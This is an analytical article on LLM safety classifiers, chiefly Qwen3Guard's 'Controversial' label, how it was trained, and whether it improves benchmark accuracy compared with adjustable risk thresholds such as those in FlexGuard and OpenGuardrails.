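NVIDIA's 2026 models use the Aegis 2.0 categories by default and also give two verdicts. The first model, described in *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, adds support for images. The second, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), combines images with custom policies. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a user asks which supplements might lower their cholesterol. The model should call this unsafe under the default policy, but safe when the operator supplies a policy that allows general advice on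 health and diet.

A custom policy serves the purpose NVIDIA intended for the mapping and gives the operator finer control, such as allowing dietary advice without allowing every other doubtful text. It doesn't always work well. On CoSA, a benchmark of custom policies, Nemotron 3.5 has an F1 of 0.72 for a game developer's policy, or 0.83 if it reasons first. For a film production company's policy, reasoning lowers the score from 0.86 to 0.73. The operator also has to write the policy, and a policy can't supply missing context.

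Operators who don't write a policy get the default, which is still the Aegis 2.0 list of categories according to NVIDIA's *nemotron-3.5-content-safety* (2026), a page the company updated in November 2026. Neither this page nor the model card mentions a mapping for "Needs Caution", so these operators can't look up whether NVIDIA trained the model to let ambiguous content through and would have to test it on their own examples.

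## How does Qwen3Guard decide what is "Controversial"?

Qwen3Guard learned the label "Controversial" mainly from disagreements between models. The Qwen team trained pairs of models, one strict and one loose, and gave the label to texts that the two classified differently. The team's written definitions instead describe content whose harm depends on context or on the application.

Qwen (2025) released the Qwen3Guard models on September 23 in two versions, each available with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The generative version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, reads a complete prompt or response and writes a verdict. Qwen3Guard-Stream checks a response while the AI is still writing it. According to Alibaba Cloud's article *Qwen3Guard*, Qwen3Guard-Gen suits tasks that don't need immediate results, such as filtering datasets.

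### Three definitions of the label

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contains three definitions of "Controversial". One, in the safety policy, covers both prompts and responses. The other two are in the instructions that Qwen3Guard-Gen receives with each text.

| Where the definition appears | A text is "Controversial" if |
| --- | --- |
| Safety policy | its harmfulness depends on context, or different applications disagree about it |
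| Instruction for prompts | it has no explicitly prohibited content, but its intent, context or possible replies could be misinterpreted, misused or exploited to produce unsafe content |
| Instruction for responses | it isn't explicitly harmful, but could become risky or offensive depending on context or audience |

Suppose a user asks what a typical phishing email looks like. This prompt is probably "Safe" under the policy, because banks and employers publish such examples and few application developers would object to it, but it is "Controversial" under the instruction for prompts, because a scammer could misuse the reply. If the AI answers with a list of warning signs, the response is probably "Safe" under the instruction for responses, because the list poses little risk to any audience.

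The instruction for prompts is very broad. A prompt is "Safe" only if it contains nothing that "could lead to prohibited content", and many questions about chemistry, medicine or computer security could do so.

The definitions can also differ in the other direction. A request for a love scene is "Controversial" under the policy, because a romance-fiction site would allow the scene and a homework helper would not. But the policy's harm category for sexual content includes any sexual description of a person. A strict reader of the instruction for prompts could therefore say that the request is explicitly for prohibited content and label it "Unsafe".

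Qwen's sample code adds the instruction automatically, so an operator who uses it supplies only the conversation. The instruction names the harm categories but leaves out the policy's explanations of them, so the model must have learned from its training examples what a category such as "Unethical Acts" includes. It probably learned what "Controversial" means in the same way. The team reports no test of how changing the definition affects the verdicts, and after more than a million training examples the wording may matter little. The way the team labelled those examples is a better guide to what the label means.

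### Where the first labels came from

The training set has 1.19 million samples, 41% of them prompts and 59% responses. About 27% of the samples are in Chinese and 22% in English. To make prompts, the team collected a few for each kind of harm and had language models write more like them. Some prompts come in pairs with similar wording, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the guard model doesn't treat "how to make" as a sign of danger. Ordinary chatbots rarely write unsafe responses, so the team got many from base models, which haven't been trained to refuse.

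People labelled some of the samples. Several of Alibaba's own Qwen models labelled the rest, and the team combined their votes, using a small set of human-labelled samples as a reference. The combined labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set, which is good agreement but leaves room for error.

Few samples had the label "Controversial" at this stage. The team attributes this to the label's ambiguity, but the method of writing prompts may also have contributed, since pairs like the bomb and the cake provide clear examples of safe and unsafe prompts but few borderline ones.

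### Making two models disagree

The team had noticed that the mix of training samples affects how strict a model becomes. When they doubled the proportion of safe samples from an even mix, the model began to call some borderline items safe that it had previously called unsafe. They then used this effect to find borderline items on purpose:

1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on half A with different ratios of safe to unsafe samples, so that one is strict and the other loose. The team used validation data to choose the ratios.
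3. Have both models judge every item in half B. If they agree, the item gets the label they agree on. If they disagree, it becomes "Controversial".
4. Train two more models on half B and have them judge half A in the same way.

The split is important because two models trained on the same item would often both repeat its old label, even if the item was borderline. Translations may have weakened this safeguard. The team translated its data into 15 more languages and doesn't mention keeping each text in the same half as its translations, so a model may have judged a Korean prompt after learning the original's label.

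A simplified formula shows why the ratio matters. A classifier's odds that an item is unsafe depend on the text and on how common unsafe items were in training:

odds(unsafe) = evidence from the text × (unsafe samples / safe samples)

An evidence value of 1 means that the text doesn't support either label. Suppose the strict model trains on two unsafe samples for every safe one, and the loose model trains on the reverse ratio. The team didn't publish its ratios, so these are invented, as are the prompts and other numbers in this example. Each model answers "unsafe" if the probability that the text is unsafe is above 50%.

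| Prompt | Evidence | Strict model: p(unsafe) | Loose model: p(unsafe) | New label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "When does the pharmacy close?" | 0.1 | 17% | 5% | Safe |
| "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" | 1.5 | 75% | 43% | Controversial |
| "Write a message threatening my landlord." | 9 | 95% | 82% | Unsafe |

The models disagree only on the question about cleaning products. With these ratios, they would disagree on any item whose evidence lies between 0.5 and 2. A model trained on an even mix would give such items a probability between 33% and 67%. Ratios of four to one and one to four would widen that range to between 20% and 80%, and more items would become "Controversial". The size of the middle group therefore depends on which ratios the team chose, and the team doesn't report how many items ended up in it.

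Real models don't follow this formula exactly. Training involves some randomness, so two models can also disagree by chance, and the procedure labels those items "Controversial" too.

### Which model was the strict one?

The Qwen3Guard technical report contradicts itself about the effect of the ratio of safe to unsafe training samples. Its description of the early experiments states that extra safe samples made a model more permissive. A few lines later, it states that the strict model was trained on extra safe samples and the loose model on extra unsafe ones, and that the strict model "consequently" tended to answer "unsafe".

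The early experiments are probably right, since they match how classifiers usually behave, and the team probably swapped the two ratios when writing up the method. The October 2025 preprint contains both statements. As of March 2026, Qwen's repository page listed no correction, and its last news item was from October 16, 2025.

If this is only a slip in the text, it doesn't affect the labels, because an item becomes "Controversial" when the two models disagree, whichever one is called strict. Other researchers who used the ratios as printed would get the same two kinds of model with the names swapped. They would probably notice when validating the models, because their "strict" model would be the more permissive one.

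### What a disagreement between the models means

The procedure finds items whose verdict flips when the training mix changes. No person has to disagree about them.

A verdict may flip because labellers guessed differently about what users wanted in prompts like the one about cleaning products, and labelled some "safe" and others "unsafe". In that case, "Controversial" means roughly what the policy says it means. But a verdict can also flip because the training data contained little similar text, such as slang in a language with few samples, or because some of the old labels were wrong. Slang that is clear to anyone who speaks the language could therefore be labelled "Controversial".

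The procedure can also miss real disputes. Suppose people disagree about whether an AI should explain how to slaughter a chicken at home, but the Qwen models that voted on the first labels all labeled such questions safe. The strict and loose models would both learn that these questions are safe, so the label would stay "Safe" despite the disagreement. This may happen fairly often, because the voting models come from one developer and probably judge many questions the same way.

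The strict and loose models were also trained on the same labels in different proportions. This makes one more likely than the other to flag content of every kind, but the two models don't represent two real policies. The method is, however, much easier to apply to 1.19 million samples than ShieldLM's written rules.

### Cleaning the labels with a larger model

Some of the new labels were bound to be wrong, so the team added a second round of relabelling, which it calls distillation. It split the data in half again, trained Qwen3-32B on each half, and used the resulting model to improve the labels in the other half. Qwen3-32B has four times as many parameters as the largest Qwen3Guard model.

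The Qwen3Guard Technical Report describes this step in only a few sentences. Presumably the teacher learned all three labels from one half of the data and then predicted them for the other half. If two models had labeled a harmless recipe differently by chance, and similar recipes were all "Safe", the teacher would probably have changed the recipe's label from "Controversial" to "Safe". But it might also have made that change to an unusual prompt that people would dispute, because that prompt wouldn't resemble the other controversial ones either.

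After this step, "Controversial" means that a larger model classified an item as similar to those that two models had labelled differently, even if the two models gave that item the same label. Qwen3Guard-Gen learned to classify new text in the same way.

Relabelling slightly improved the 4-billion-parameter model's scores. Average F1 on prompts rose by 0.5 points under strict mapping and 1.1 under loose mapping, and on responses it rose by 0.5 and 0.8 points. The strict gain on prompts comes entirely from ToxicChat, where F1 rose by 3.3 points, while the small changes on the other six datasets cancel out. The scores don't show whether the teacher gave the middle label to the right items.

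### From whole responses to single tokens

Qwen3Guard-Stream classifies the prompt once, when it is complete, and then classifies the response again after each token (a word or piece of a word) that the language model writes. According to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, each label is based on all the tokens so far. A "Controversial" label on a token therefore applies to the response up to that point, and the token itself may be harmless.

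The model has two small classifiers attached to its last layer, one for prompts and one for responses. Each returns probabilities for the three safety labels and for the harm categories. Training the classifier for responses required a label for every token, but the team had only one label for each response. People could not easily supply the rest, because annotators often disagree about the exact token at which a response becomes unsafe. The team instead used other models to find the point where the trouble starts in each unsafe or controversial response:

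1. Cut the response off after a given token.
2. Have several language models continue the text, and have Qwen3Guard-Gen judge each completed response. The token fails this check if at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or controversial.
3. Have a large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judge the cut-off text as "safe" or "unsafe" without guessing what comes next.
4. Find the first token that fails both checks. This token and all later ones get the label of the whole response, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

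With 20 continuations, for example, at least 17 would have to be unsafe or controversial. The team chose 85% because it matched human labels well in a pilot. Step 3 uses a judge because language models sometimes produce harmful continuations of a harmless opening, which would make the opening seem risky.

Suppose a five-sentence response is labeled "Controversial" because of a crude joke in the third sentence, and the last word of the joke is the first token to fail both checks. Everything before that word counts as safe, while the word itself and the last two sentences count as "Controversial", even if those sentences are about the weather. This is reasonable because the response still contains the joke.

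The severity of the label is harder to justify. If the fifth sentence were a serious threat, the whole response would be "Unsafe", and the last word of the joke in the third sentence could be "Unsafe" too, even though the text up to that word would be the same. Qwen3Guard-Stream labels the third sentence without access to the fifth, so it would have to learn two different labels for the same text. At best, it could learn how often such jokes lead to something worse.

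The checks don't distinguish the middle label from "Unsafe" either. Step 2 counts unsafe and controversial continuations together, and the judge in step 3 has no middle option. A controversial response therefore gets a starting point only if the judge labels some part of it "unsafe". The team doesn't explain what it did with controversial responses that the judge labeled safe throughout. If it dropped them or counted all their tokens as safe, the streaming version learned "Controversial" only from the more serious cases, and its middle label covers fewer cases than the generative version's.

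A model that classifies every token can have hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm in a single response. If each token in a harmless 500-token response had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being falsely flagged, 39% of such responses would get at least one false flag. In its tests, the team therefore flagged a response only when two tokens in a row were labeled "Unsafe" or "Controversial", in any combination. Real errors tend to cluster, so this rule removes fewer of them than it would if they were independent.

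Operators can also combine the verdicts differently. Mozilla's software for running the model keeps the worst verdict on any token, according to its documentation page, *qwen3 guard stream*. One "Unsafe" token therefore makes the overall verdict "Unsafe", however many tokens are "Controversial".

To test how quickly the streaming version reacts, annotators marked the first sentence in which a response became unsafe or controversial. In 86% of 813 responses, the first token the model flagged was in that sentence. Another 569 samples also included the AI's reasoning, which is often long and informal, before its answer. In about 67% of these, the model detected the problem within the first 128 tokens.

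These results probably overstate how well the model handles disputed text, because the team first removed samples that the annotators labeled inconsistently. The test also treats "unsafe" and "controversial" as one group, so it doesn't measure whether the model can tell them apart partway through a response. The team warns that the streaming version may be less reliable on ambiguous phrases early in a response, when it has little context.

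## Does the third label make a guard model more accurate?

On English prompts, Qwen3Guard clearly beats older guard models only if the evaluator counts "Controversial" as safe on some benchmarks and unsafe on others, depending on which scores better. If the evaluator makes the same choice for every benchmark, Qwen3Guard scores slightly below the best older model. On AI responses, it beats the older models with either choice, but so does a version trained without the "Controversial" label.

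### Where the average of 90.0 comes from

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* covers seven sets of English prompts. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100) for the largest generative Qwen3Guard model, with 8 billion parameters, and for PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the older two-label model with the highest average.

| Benchmark | Strict mapping | Loose mapping | Higher of the two | PolyGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
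| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| Sum | 603.6 | 604.1 | 630.0 | 609.0 |
| Average (sum / 7) | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

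The Qwen team's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mapping for each benchmark, according to a note under its table. PolyGuard's 87.0 comes from a single setting. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a competing guard model, averages Qwen's published scores with one mapping at a time and also gets 86.2 and 86.3.

The choice of average matters even more for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Its headline average of 88.1 is higher than that of any older model in the comparison, but with a single mapping it averages 84.7 (strict) or 84.6 (loose), below both PolyGuard and WildGuard-7B (85.8).

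Choosing after the fact would also raise the older models' scores. Taking the best score among the seven older models on each benchmark gives an average of 89.0. Qwen3Guard still does slightly better, averaging 90.0 when the better of its settings is chosen for each benchmark. That is a good result, but it doesn't show that Qwen3Guard is more accurate at a fixed setting.

### Why the better mapping changes

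F1 can also be written in terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × unsafe items flagged / (all items flagged + all unsafe items)

Switching from loose to strict mapping adds the "Controversial" items to those flagged. F1 rises if the share of these items that are unsafe is more than half the F1 under loose mapping. The break-even share is 41% on ToxicChat (half of 82.8%) and 38% on Aegis.

The published scores also limit what share of "Controversial" prompts could have been unsafe. The Qwen team generally followed the test settings of *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which counts 362 unsafe and 2,491 safe prompts in ToxicChat. If Qwen3Guard flagged no safe prompts there under loose mapping, its F1 of 82.8 means that it caught 256 of the 362 unsafe ones. If it labelled the other 106 "Controversial", strict mapping would catch every unsafe prompt, and an F1 of 68.9 would require 689 flagged prompts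 in total. The 433 prompts flagged only under strict mapping would be the "Controversial" ones, and 106 of them, or 24%, would be unsafe. Every other combination that fits the two scores gives a lower share.

The same calculation gives at most about 26% for OpenAI's dataset. For Aegis, with 233 unsafe and 126 safe prompts, it gives at least about 67%. So if the test sets were the same, the prompts that Qwen3Guard called "Controversial" were mostly unsafe by Aegis's labels but mostly safe by the labels of the other two benchmarks.

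The Qwen team attributes this to policy, since Aegis has stricter guidelines than OpenAI's dataset. Kavumba and colleagues likewise suggest that a policy mismatch explains why loose mapping does so well on ToxicChat and OpenAI's data. But the benchmarks also contain different prompts. Only 13% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe, compared with 31% of OpenAI's and 65% of Aegis's. Even if all the annotators used one policy, a doubtful-looking prompt would more often be safe in a collection of mostly harmless questions. To separate the two explanations, the same annotators would have to label prompts from both kinds of benchmark.

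NVIDIA's middle label, "Needs Caution", may also affect the results. The gap between Qwen3Guard's mappings shrinks from 15.4 points on Aegis to 3.6 on Aegis 2.0. This would make sense if "Needs Caution" prompts counted as unsafe in the first test and safe in the second, as they seem to have in NVIDIA's own experiments.

Two of the seven benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, contain only unsafe items, so they can't penalise strictness. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 100. They do show how many more unsafe prompts are missed under loose mapping. On SimpleSafetyTests, the two F1 scores correspond to 1 missed prompt out of 100 under strict mapping and 5 under loose mapping, so Qwen3Guard labelled 4 of the 100 prompts "Controversial". It gave the same label to 7 of the 239 HarmBench prompts.

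The choice of benchmarks therefore affects which mapping has the better average. Ding and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model on five prompt benchmarks, leaving out the first Aegis and both all-unsafe sets. Loose mapping averaged 84.0 and strict mapping 79.7. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model from another team at Alibaba, uses ten prompt benchmarks and reports 78.1 for loose mapping, 77.7 for strict mapping and 79.4 for PolyGuard.

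### The same model without the label

Comparisons with PolyGuard don't isolate the effect of the label, because the models also differ in training data and base model. The Qwen team tested the label more directly by training its 4-billion-parameter model with and without it. The scores with the label match those the team reports for the model before distillation (the second round of relabelling), so they differ slightly from the finished model's.

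| Benchmark | Without the label | Strict mapping | Loose mapping | Higher of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 | 90.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 | 88.5 |
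| Sum | 600.7 | 599.0 | 595.9 | 626.0 |
| Average (sum / 7) | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 | 89.4 |

When the same mapping is used for every benchmark, the model with the third label scores slightly worse than the one without it, but the differences of 0.2 and 0.7 points are small enough to be chance. When the better mapping is chosen for each benchmark, the model with the label scores 3.6 points higher, and nearly all of that gain comes from ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and Aegis.

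On each of those three benchmarks, the model without the label scores between the two mappings of the model that has the label. This is probably because its operating point lies between theirs, too strict for ToxicChat and not strict enough for Aegis. If so, moving its threshold would have recovered at least part of the 3.6 points.

NVIDIA's two models from 2024, one defensive and one permissive, fit the same pattern. Rao and colleagues tested both on five prompt benchmarks, and each averaged 80.0. Taking the better score on each benchmark gives an average of (73.0 + 74.7 + 84.8 + 100 + 77.7) / 5 = 82.0.

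### Is it fair to choose the mapping?

In practice, the third label probably does make a guard model more accurate. An operator usually has one policy and knows roughly how strict it is. No one runs a product under seven conflicting policies, so the fixed-mapping average of 86 doesn't describe a real deployment. On ToxicChat, switching from strict to loose mapping raises F1 from 68.9 to 82.8, and an operator with similar content and a similar policy should see a similar gain. The switch is also easy to make. Mozilla's page *qwen3 guard* explains that a single setting in its software for running guard models decides whether "Controversial" content passes.

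An operator who isn't sure which mapping fits can label a small sample of "Controversial" prompts and see whether more than about 40% of them should be blocked. If the true share were 25%, a random sample of 30 would point to the wrong mapping only about 2% of the time. (The 40% rule assumes that the operator wants the highest F1, which penalises a missed unsafe prompt and a wrongly flagged safe one equally. A service for children would probably use a lower figure.)

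After seeing the test results, the Qwen team chose whether to count "Controversial" as safe or unsafe, which can inflate scores. But there were only two options, and their scores differed by 12 to 15 points on the benchmarks that matter most, so a small validation set would nearly always have led to the same choices. The larger problem is that most of the older models in the comparison were scored without such a choice, although many could have allowed one.

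### The missing comparison

An operator can move the threshold of a two-label guard model, so the fair test of the third label would be against a two-label model whose threshold is tuned for each benchmark. The Qwen team already had a suitable model, the 4-billion-parameter version trained without the third label. The team could have used part of each benchmark to find the threshold with the highest F1, scored the model on the rest, and compared the result with the three-label model's 89.4.

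If the tuned model came close to 89.4, the third label would have added little beyond a second operating point. Strict mapping flags everything that loose mapping flags, so Qwen3Guard's two mappings work like two fixed positions of a threshold. A threshold that can take any position should do at least as well on the same ranking of prompts. If the tuned model stayed well below 89.4, learning the third label must also have made Qwen3Guard better at ranking prompts by risk. That is possible, since the label marked which training examples were borderline instead of forcing each one to be safe or unsafe.

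The published results include only a partial version of this test. Google's ShieldGemma answers yes or no with a probability, and *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports its "optimal F1", presumably the score at the best threshold for each benchmark. The 9-billion-parameter version scores 82.1 on OpenAI's dataset and 69.4 on ToxicChat. The Qwen team's table contains the same two numbers, so it apparently compares Qwen's model with a version of ShieldGemma whose threshold was tuned on those benchmarks.

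ShieldGemma scores 82.1, slightly better than the largest Qwen3Guard model's 81.3 under loose mapping. But it is more than 13 points behind on ToxicChat, so tuning the threshold can't make up for ranking examples poorly. ShieldGemma also has different training data and a different base model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the third label. Ding and colleagues tuned thresholds for several two-label models, but on their own benchmark, FlexBench.

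A model can also do well on these seven benchmarks without a middle label or a tuned threshold. StreamGuard, the 8-billion-parameter model that Kavumba and colleagues built, averages 88.2 with its threshold fixed at 0.5. It had the advantage of training on the ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0 training sets, so it could learn those benchmarks' policies directly. Even so, its F1 on ToxicChat is only 77.4, 5.4 points below Qwen3Guard with loose mapping.

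### Why does the mapping matter less for responses?

On seven sets of English responses, the largest Qwen3Guard model averages 83.6 under strict mapping and 82.4 under loose mapping. Picking the better mapping for each set raises the average to 83.9, 0.3 points more than strict mapping. WildGuard-7B, the best older model in this comparison, averages 79.9.

The label isn't the main reason for this lead. The 4-billion-parameter model averages an F1 of 82.2 on responses without the label and 83.1 with it under strict mapping. Most of the difference comes from one benchmark, which the Qwen team built from the reasoning traces and answers of reasoning models. F1 on that benchmark rises from 77.1 to 82.5, while the average gain on the other six is 0.2 points.

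For the largest model, scores under the two mappings differ by an average of 7.5 points on prompt benchmarks and 1.8 on response benchmarks. The widest gap on responses is on SafeRLHF, where strict mapping scores 70.5 and loose mapping 64.2. The difference between prompts and responses comes partly from the choice of datasets, since the three prompt benchmarks with the widest gaps have no counterpart among the response benchmarks. HarmBench, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardTest appear in both groups, and their average gap is still larger for prompts (2.8 points) than for responses (0.9).

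Other evaluators also found smaller gaps between strict and loose mapping on responses than on prompts. In tests by Ding and colleagues, strict mapping averaged 87.4 on responses and loose mapping 87.6. The difference between prompts and responses is weaker in the *YuFeng-XGuard* scores, where the gap averages 8.0 points per prompt benchmark and 3.9 per response benchmark. The mapping can still matter a great deal for responses, since most of that 3.9-point average comes from one benchmark, S-Eval, where strict mapping scores 78.5 on responses and loose mapping 62.9.

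The smaller gaps on responses fit the Qwen team's hypothesis that dataset makers disagree about whether to let borderline prompts through. Suppose a user asks how shoplifters get past security tags. Dataset makers who rely on the AI to answer well would label the prompt safe, and those who want to block risky prompts would label it unsafe. But if the AI replies with advice for shop owners on where to put the tags, both groups might label the response safe, because they no longer have to guess how the AI will answer.

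Responses do not seem to be easier to judge than prompts under a single policy. In WildGuardTest, three annotators judged each prompt and its response under the same policy. Rao and colleagues report that their agreement was 0.55 on whether prompts were harmful and 0.50 on whether responses were, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The wider gaps on prompts therefore more likely come from differences between the datasets, as the Qwen team suspects. A direct test would need annotators from both kinds of dataset to label the same prompts, first alone and then with the responses.

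## Could a risk score with an adjustable threshold do the same job?

A risk score with an adjustable threshold can do most of the same job. If a guard model gives each text a risk score, the operator can reproduce both the strict and the loose mapping or choose any setting between them. But one score can't separate moderately harmful content from content whose harmfulness is unclear. One threshold, like one mapping, also doesn't suit an operator who is strict about some topics and relaxed about others.

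### Two cut-offs on one score

Suppose a guard model gives each text a score s between 0 and 1, and two cut-offs turn the score into labels:

- safe if s < 0.3
- middle if 0.3 ≤ s < 0.7
- unsafe if s ≥ 0.7

If the middle label covers scores from 0.3 up to 0.7, strict mapping flags every text that scores 0.3 or more, and loose mapping flags every text that scores 0.7 or more. These are two operating points on one precision-recall curve. An operator who has the score can use either threshold or another, such as 0.5 or 0.9. Texts that scored 0.31 and 0.69 get the same middle label, so an operator who has only the label can't tell them apart.

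Qwen3Guard's "Controversial" label came from a strict and a loose model trained on the same labels, which is close to using one risk score with two thresholds. NVIDIA's defensive and permissive models, which have nearly equal AUPRC, also fit this description.

Wang and Li (2025) argue in *OpenGuardrails* that a threshold should replace the middle label. They object that "Controversial" lumps uncertain content together, so the operator has to accept or reject all of it. Their guard model answers "safe" or "unsafe", and their software compares the probability of "unsafe" with a threshold that the operator can change for each request. They suggest presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

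Qwen3Guard can have an adjustable threshold, contrary to Wang and Li's further claim that writing its verdict as text rules one out. The model writes "Safety:" and then the verdict, and anyone who runs it can read its raw scores for the possible verdicts. Ding and colleagues used those scores to set thresholds, and *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) used the model's probabilities to measure how well it ranks texts.

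On six sets of English prompts, Wang and Li's model has an average F1 of 87.1. The largest Qwen3Guard model averages 84.3 with loose mapping on every set and 88.3 with the better mapping for each set. The models differ in size and training data, so these averages are weak evidence about how thresholds compare with labels.

### What a third probability adds

A model with three labels computes three probabilities that add up to 1. Two of them can vary independently, so a single score can't hold all the information in them.

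| | Safe | Middle | Unsafe | Unsafe / (unsafe + safe) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text A | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Text B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A score based only on "safe" and "unsafe" is 0.50 for both texts. But text A is probably either clearly fine or clearly harmful, and the model can't classify it reliably. It might be a message in slang that was rare in the training data. Text B is probably borderline, like a request for a slightly cruel joke. More training data could help the model classify text A as safe or unsafe, but for text B it might only raise the probability of the middle label.

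Which text is riskier depends on the operator. Let w be the share of middle content that the operator's policy forbids. If w is the same for all middle content, the probability that the operator would want to block a text is:

risk = p(unsafe) + w × p(middle)

For text A this is 0.45 + 0.10w, and for text B it is 0.10 + 0.80w. The two are equal when w is 0.5, so operators on either side of that value should rank the texts in opposite orders. A permissive operator with w = 0.25 gets 0.48 for A and 0.30 for B, while a stricter one with w = 0.75 gets 0.53 for A and 0.70 for B. A single score ranks the texts in only one order, so adjusting the threshold cannot serve both operators. The loss is small if texts like A are rare.

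An operator can also combine a middle label with a threshold. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents that chooses between executing an action, asking a human and refusing. If "refuse" is the most probable choice, the guard refuses. Otherwise it ignores that option and compares the following number with a threshold:

p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

Raising the threshold makes the guard ask more often but doesn't change what it refuses. With the same rule, Qwen3Guard's operators could move the boundary between "Safe" and "Controversial" without changing what is labeled "Unsafe".

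### How FlexGuard learns to score severity

Ding and colleagues built FlexBench, a benchmark for adjustable strictness, and FlexGuard, a guard model that outputs a score. FlexBench has the five severity tiers and three cut-offs described earlier. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses from existing datasets such as ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Each set of 2,000 has 1,000 benign items and 250 in each of the other four tiers. The unsafe share is therefore 50% under the strict cut-off, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one.

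A language model first proposed a harm category and a tier for each item and gave its reasons. Five annotators each checked and corrected the proposals for a separate part of the data, then reviewed a different part. A senior annotator settled any differences. The proposals increased the number of items an annotator could handle from 25 an hour to about 90, which leaves 40 seconds per item. The language model and the annotators agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, so the annotators didn't just accept every proposal, but seeing the proposals first may still have influenced them.

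FlexGuard writes out its reasoning, then a category and a risk score from 0 to 100, with 20 points for each tier. Public training data has labels but no such scores, so Ding and colleagues had to create them:

1. They had a language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, score texts from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard's training data according to a written rubric. In a test on 1,000 items, it had agreed with human annotators more often than GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1.
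2. They rescaled each score to fit the text's original label, so that safe texts score between 0 and 40 and unsafe texts between 40 and 100. A raw score of 70 becomes 28 if the text's label is "safe" and 82 if it is "unsafe".
3. They trained Qwen3-8B to produce the reasoning, category and score.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning. The model earned 1 point for the right category and lost 1 for a wrong one, and it earned 2 − 4 × (error / largest possible error) for the score. If the right score is 80, the largest possible error is 80, so an answer of 60 earns 1 point.

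Operators can set the threshold at a tier boundary (20, 40 or 60) or label some examples and pick the threshold with the highest F1.

Step 2 carries earlier decisions into the new scores. For example, if the Aegis 2.0 labels followed NVIDIA's loose mapping, texts that annotators had marked "Needs Caution" counted as safe and could not score above 40.

The rubric also mixes severity with clarity of intent. It puts prompts with "vague intent" between 41 and 60, in the same tier as incomplete requests for something harmful. A score of 50 can mean that a prompt is moderately bad or that the user's intent is unclear, the same ambiguity that "Controversial" has. The rubric includes a separate confidence value for the language model to report, but FlexGuard doesn't output one.

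### Does FlexGuard beat Qwen3Guard?

The table shows F1 scores on FlexBench for FlexGuard and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen. For the rows marked "tuned", Ding and colleagues used separate validation data to choose a threshold for each cut-off. The first row shows the scores a program would get by flagging every item.

| | Prompts: strict | moderate | loose | Responses: strict | moderate | loose |
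| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mapping | 82.6 | 71.4 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 79.4 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mapping | 58.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 | 70.6 | 82.2 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| FlexGuard, tier boundaries | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| FlexGuard, tuned | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

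Qwen3Guard's results on prompts give the cleanest comparison of a threshold with a middle label, because both use the same model. The tuned threshold beats the better mapping by only 0.5 points under the strict cut-off and 0.3 under the loose one, but by 3.9 under the moderate cut-off, which neither mapping suits. The formal relation predicts this pattern, because each mapping is adequate near its own operating point and the threshold helps between them.

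On responses, however, the tuned threshold does worse than plain loose mapping under all three cut-offs, by 1.0 to 1.4 points. A likely cause is that Ding and colleagues calculated Qwen3Guard's risk from the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" and left out "Controversial". Suppose one text has probabilities of 0.02 for safe, 0.90 for controversial and 0.08 for unsafe. Its score is 0.08 / 0.10, or 0.80. Another text with 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 scores only 0.68. The text that Qwen3Guard labels "Controversial" thus gets a higher risk score than the one it labels "Unsafe". Including the middle probability, as in the risk formula above, would avoid this.

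The tuning also seems to have gone wrong for at least one other model. Under the moderate cut-off, WildGuard has an F1 of 77.5 on responses without tuning and 54.55 with it. Flagging every response would give exactly 54.55, so the tuned threshold was probably so low that every response exceeded it.

On prompts, FlexGuard is 1.0 point ahead of the tuned Qwen3Guard under the strict cut-off, 7.9 ahead under the moderate one and 11.2 ahead under the loose one. A better formula might narrow these gaps, but closing them would take a large improvement. On responses, FlexGuard is ahead of Qwen3Guard's untuned loose mapping by 5.2 points under the strict cut-off, 0.5 under the moderate one and 1.7 under the loose one.

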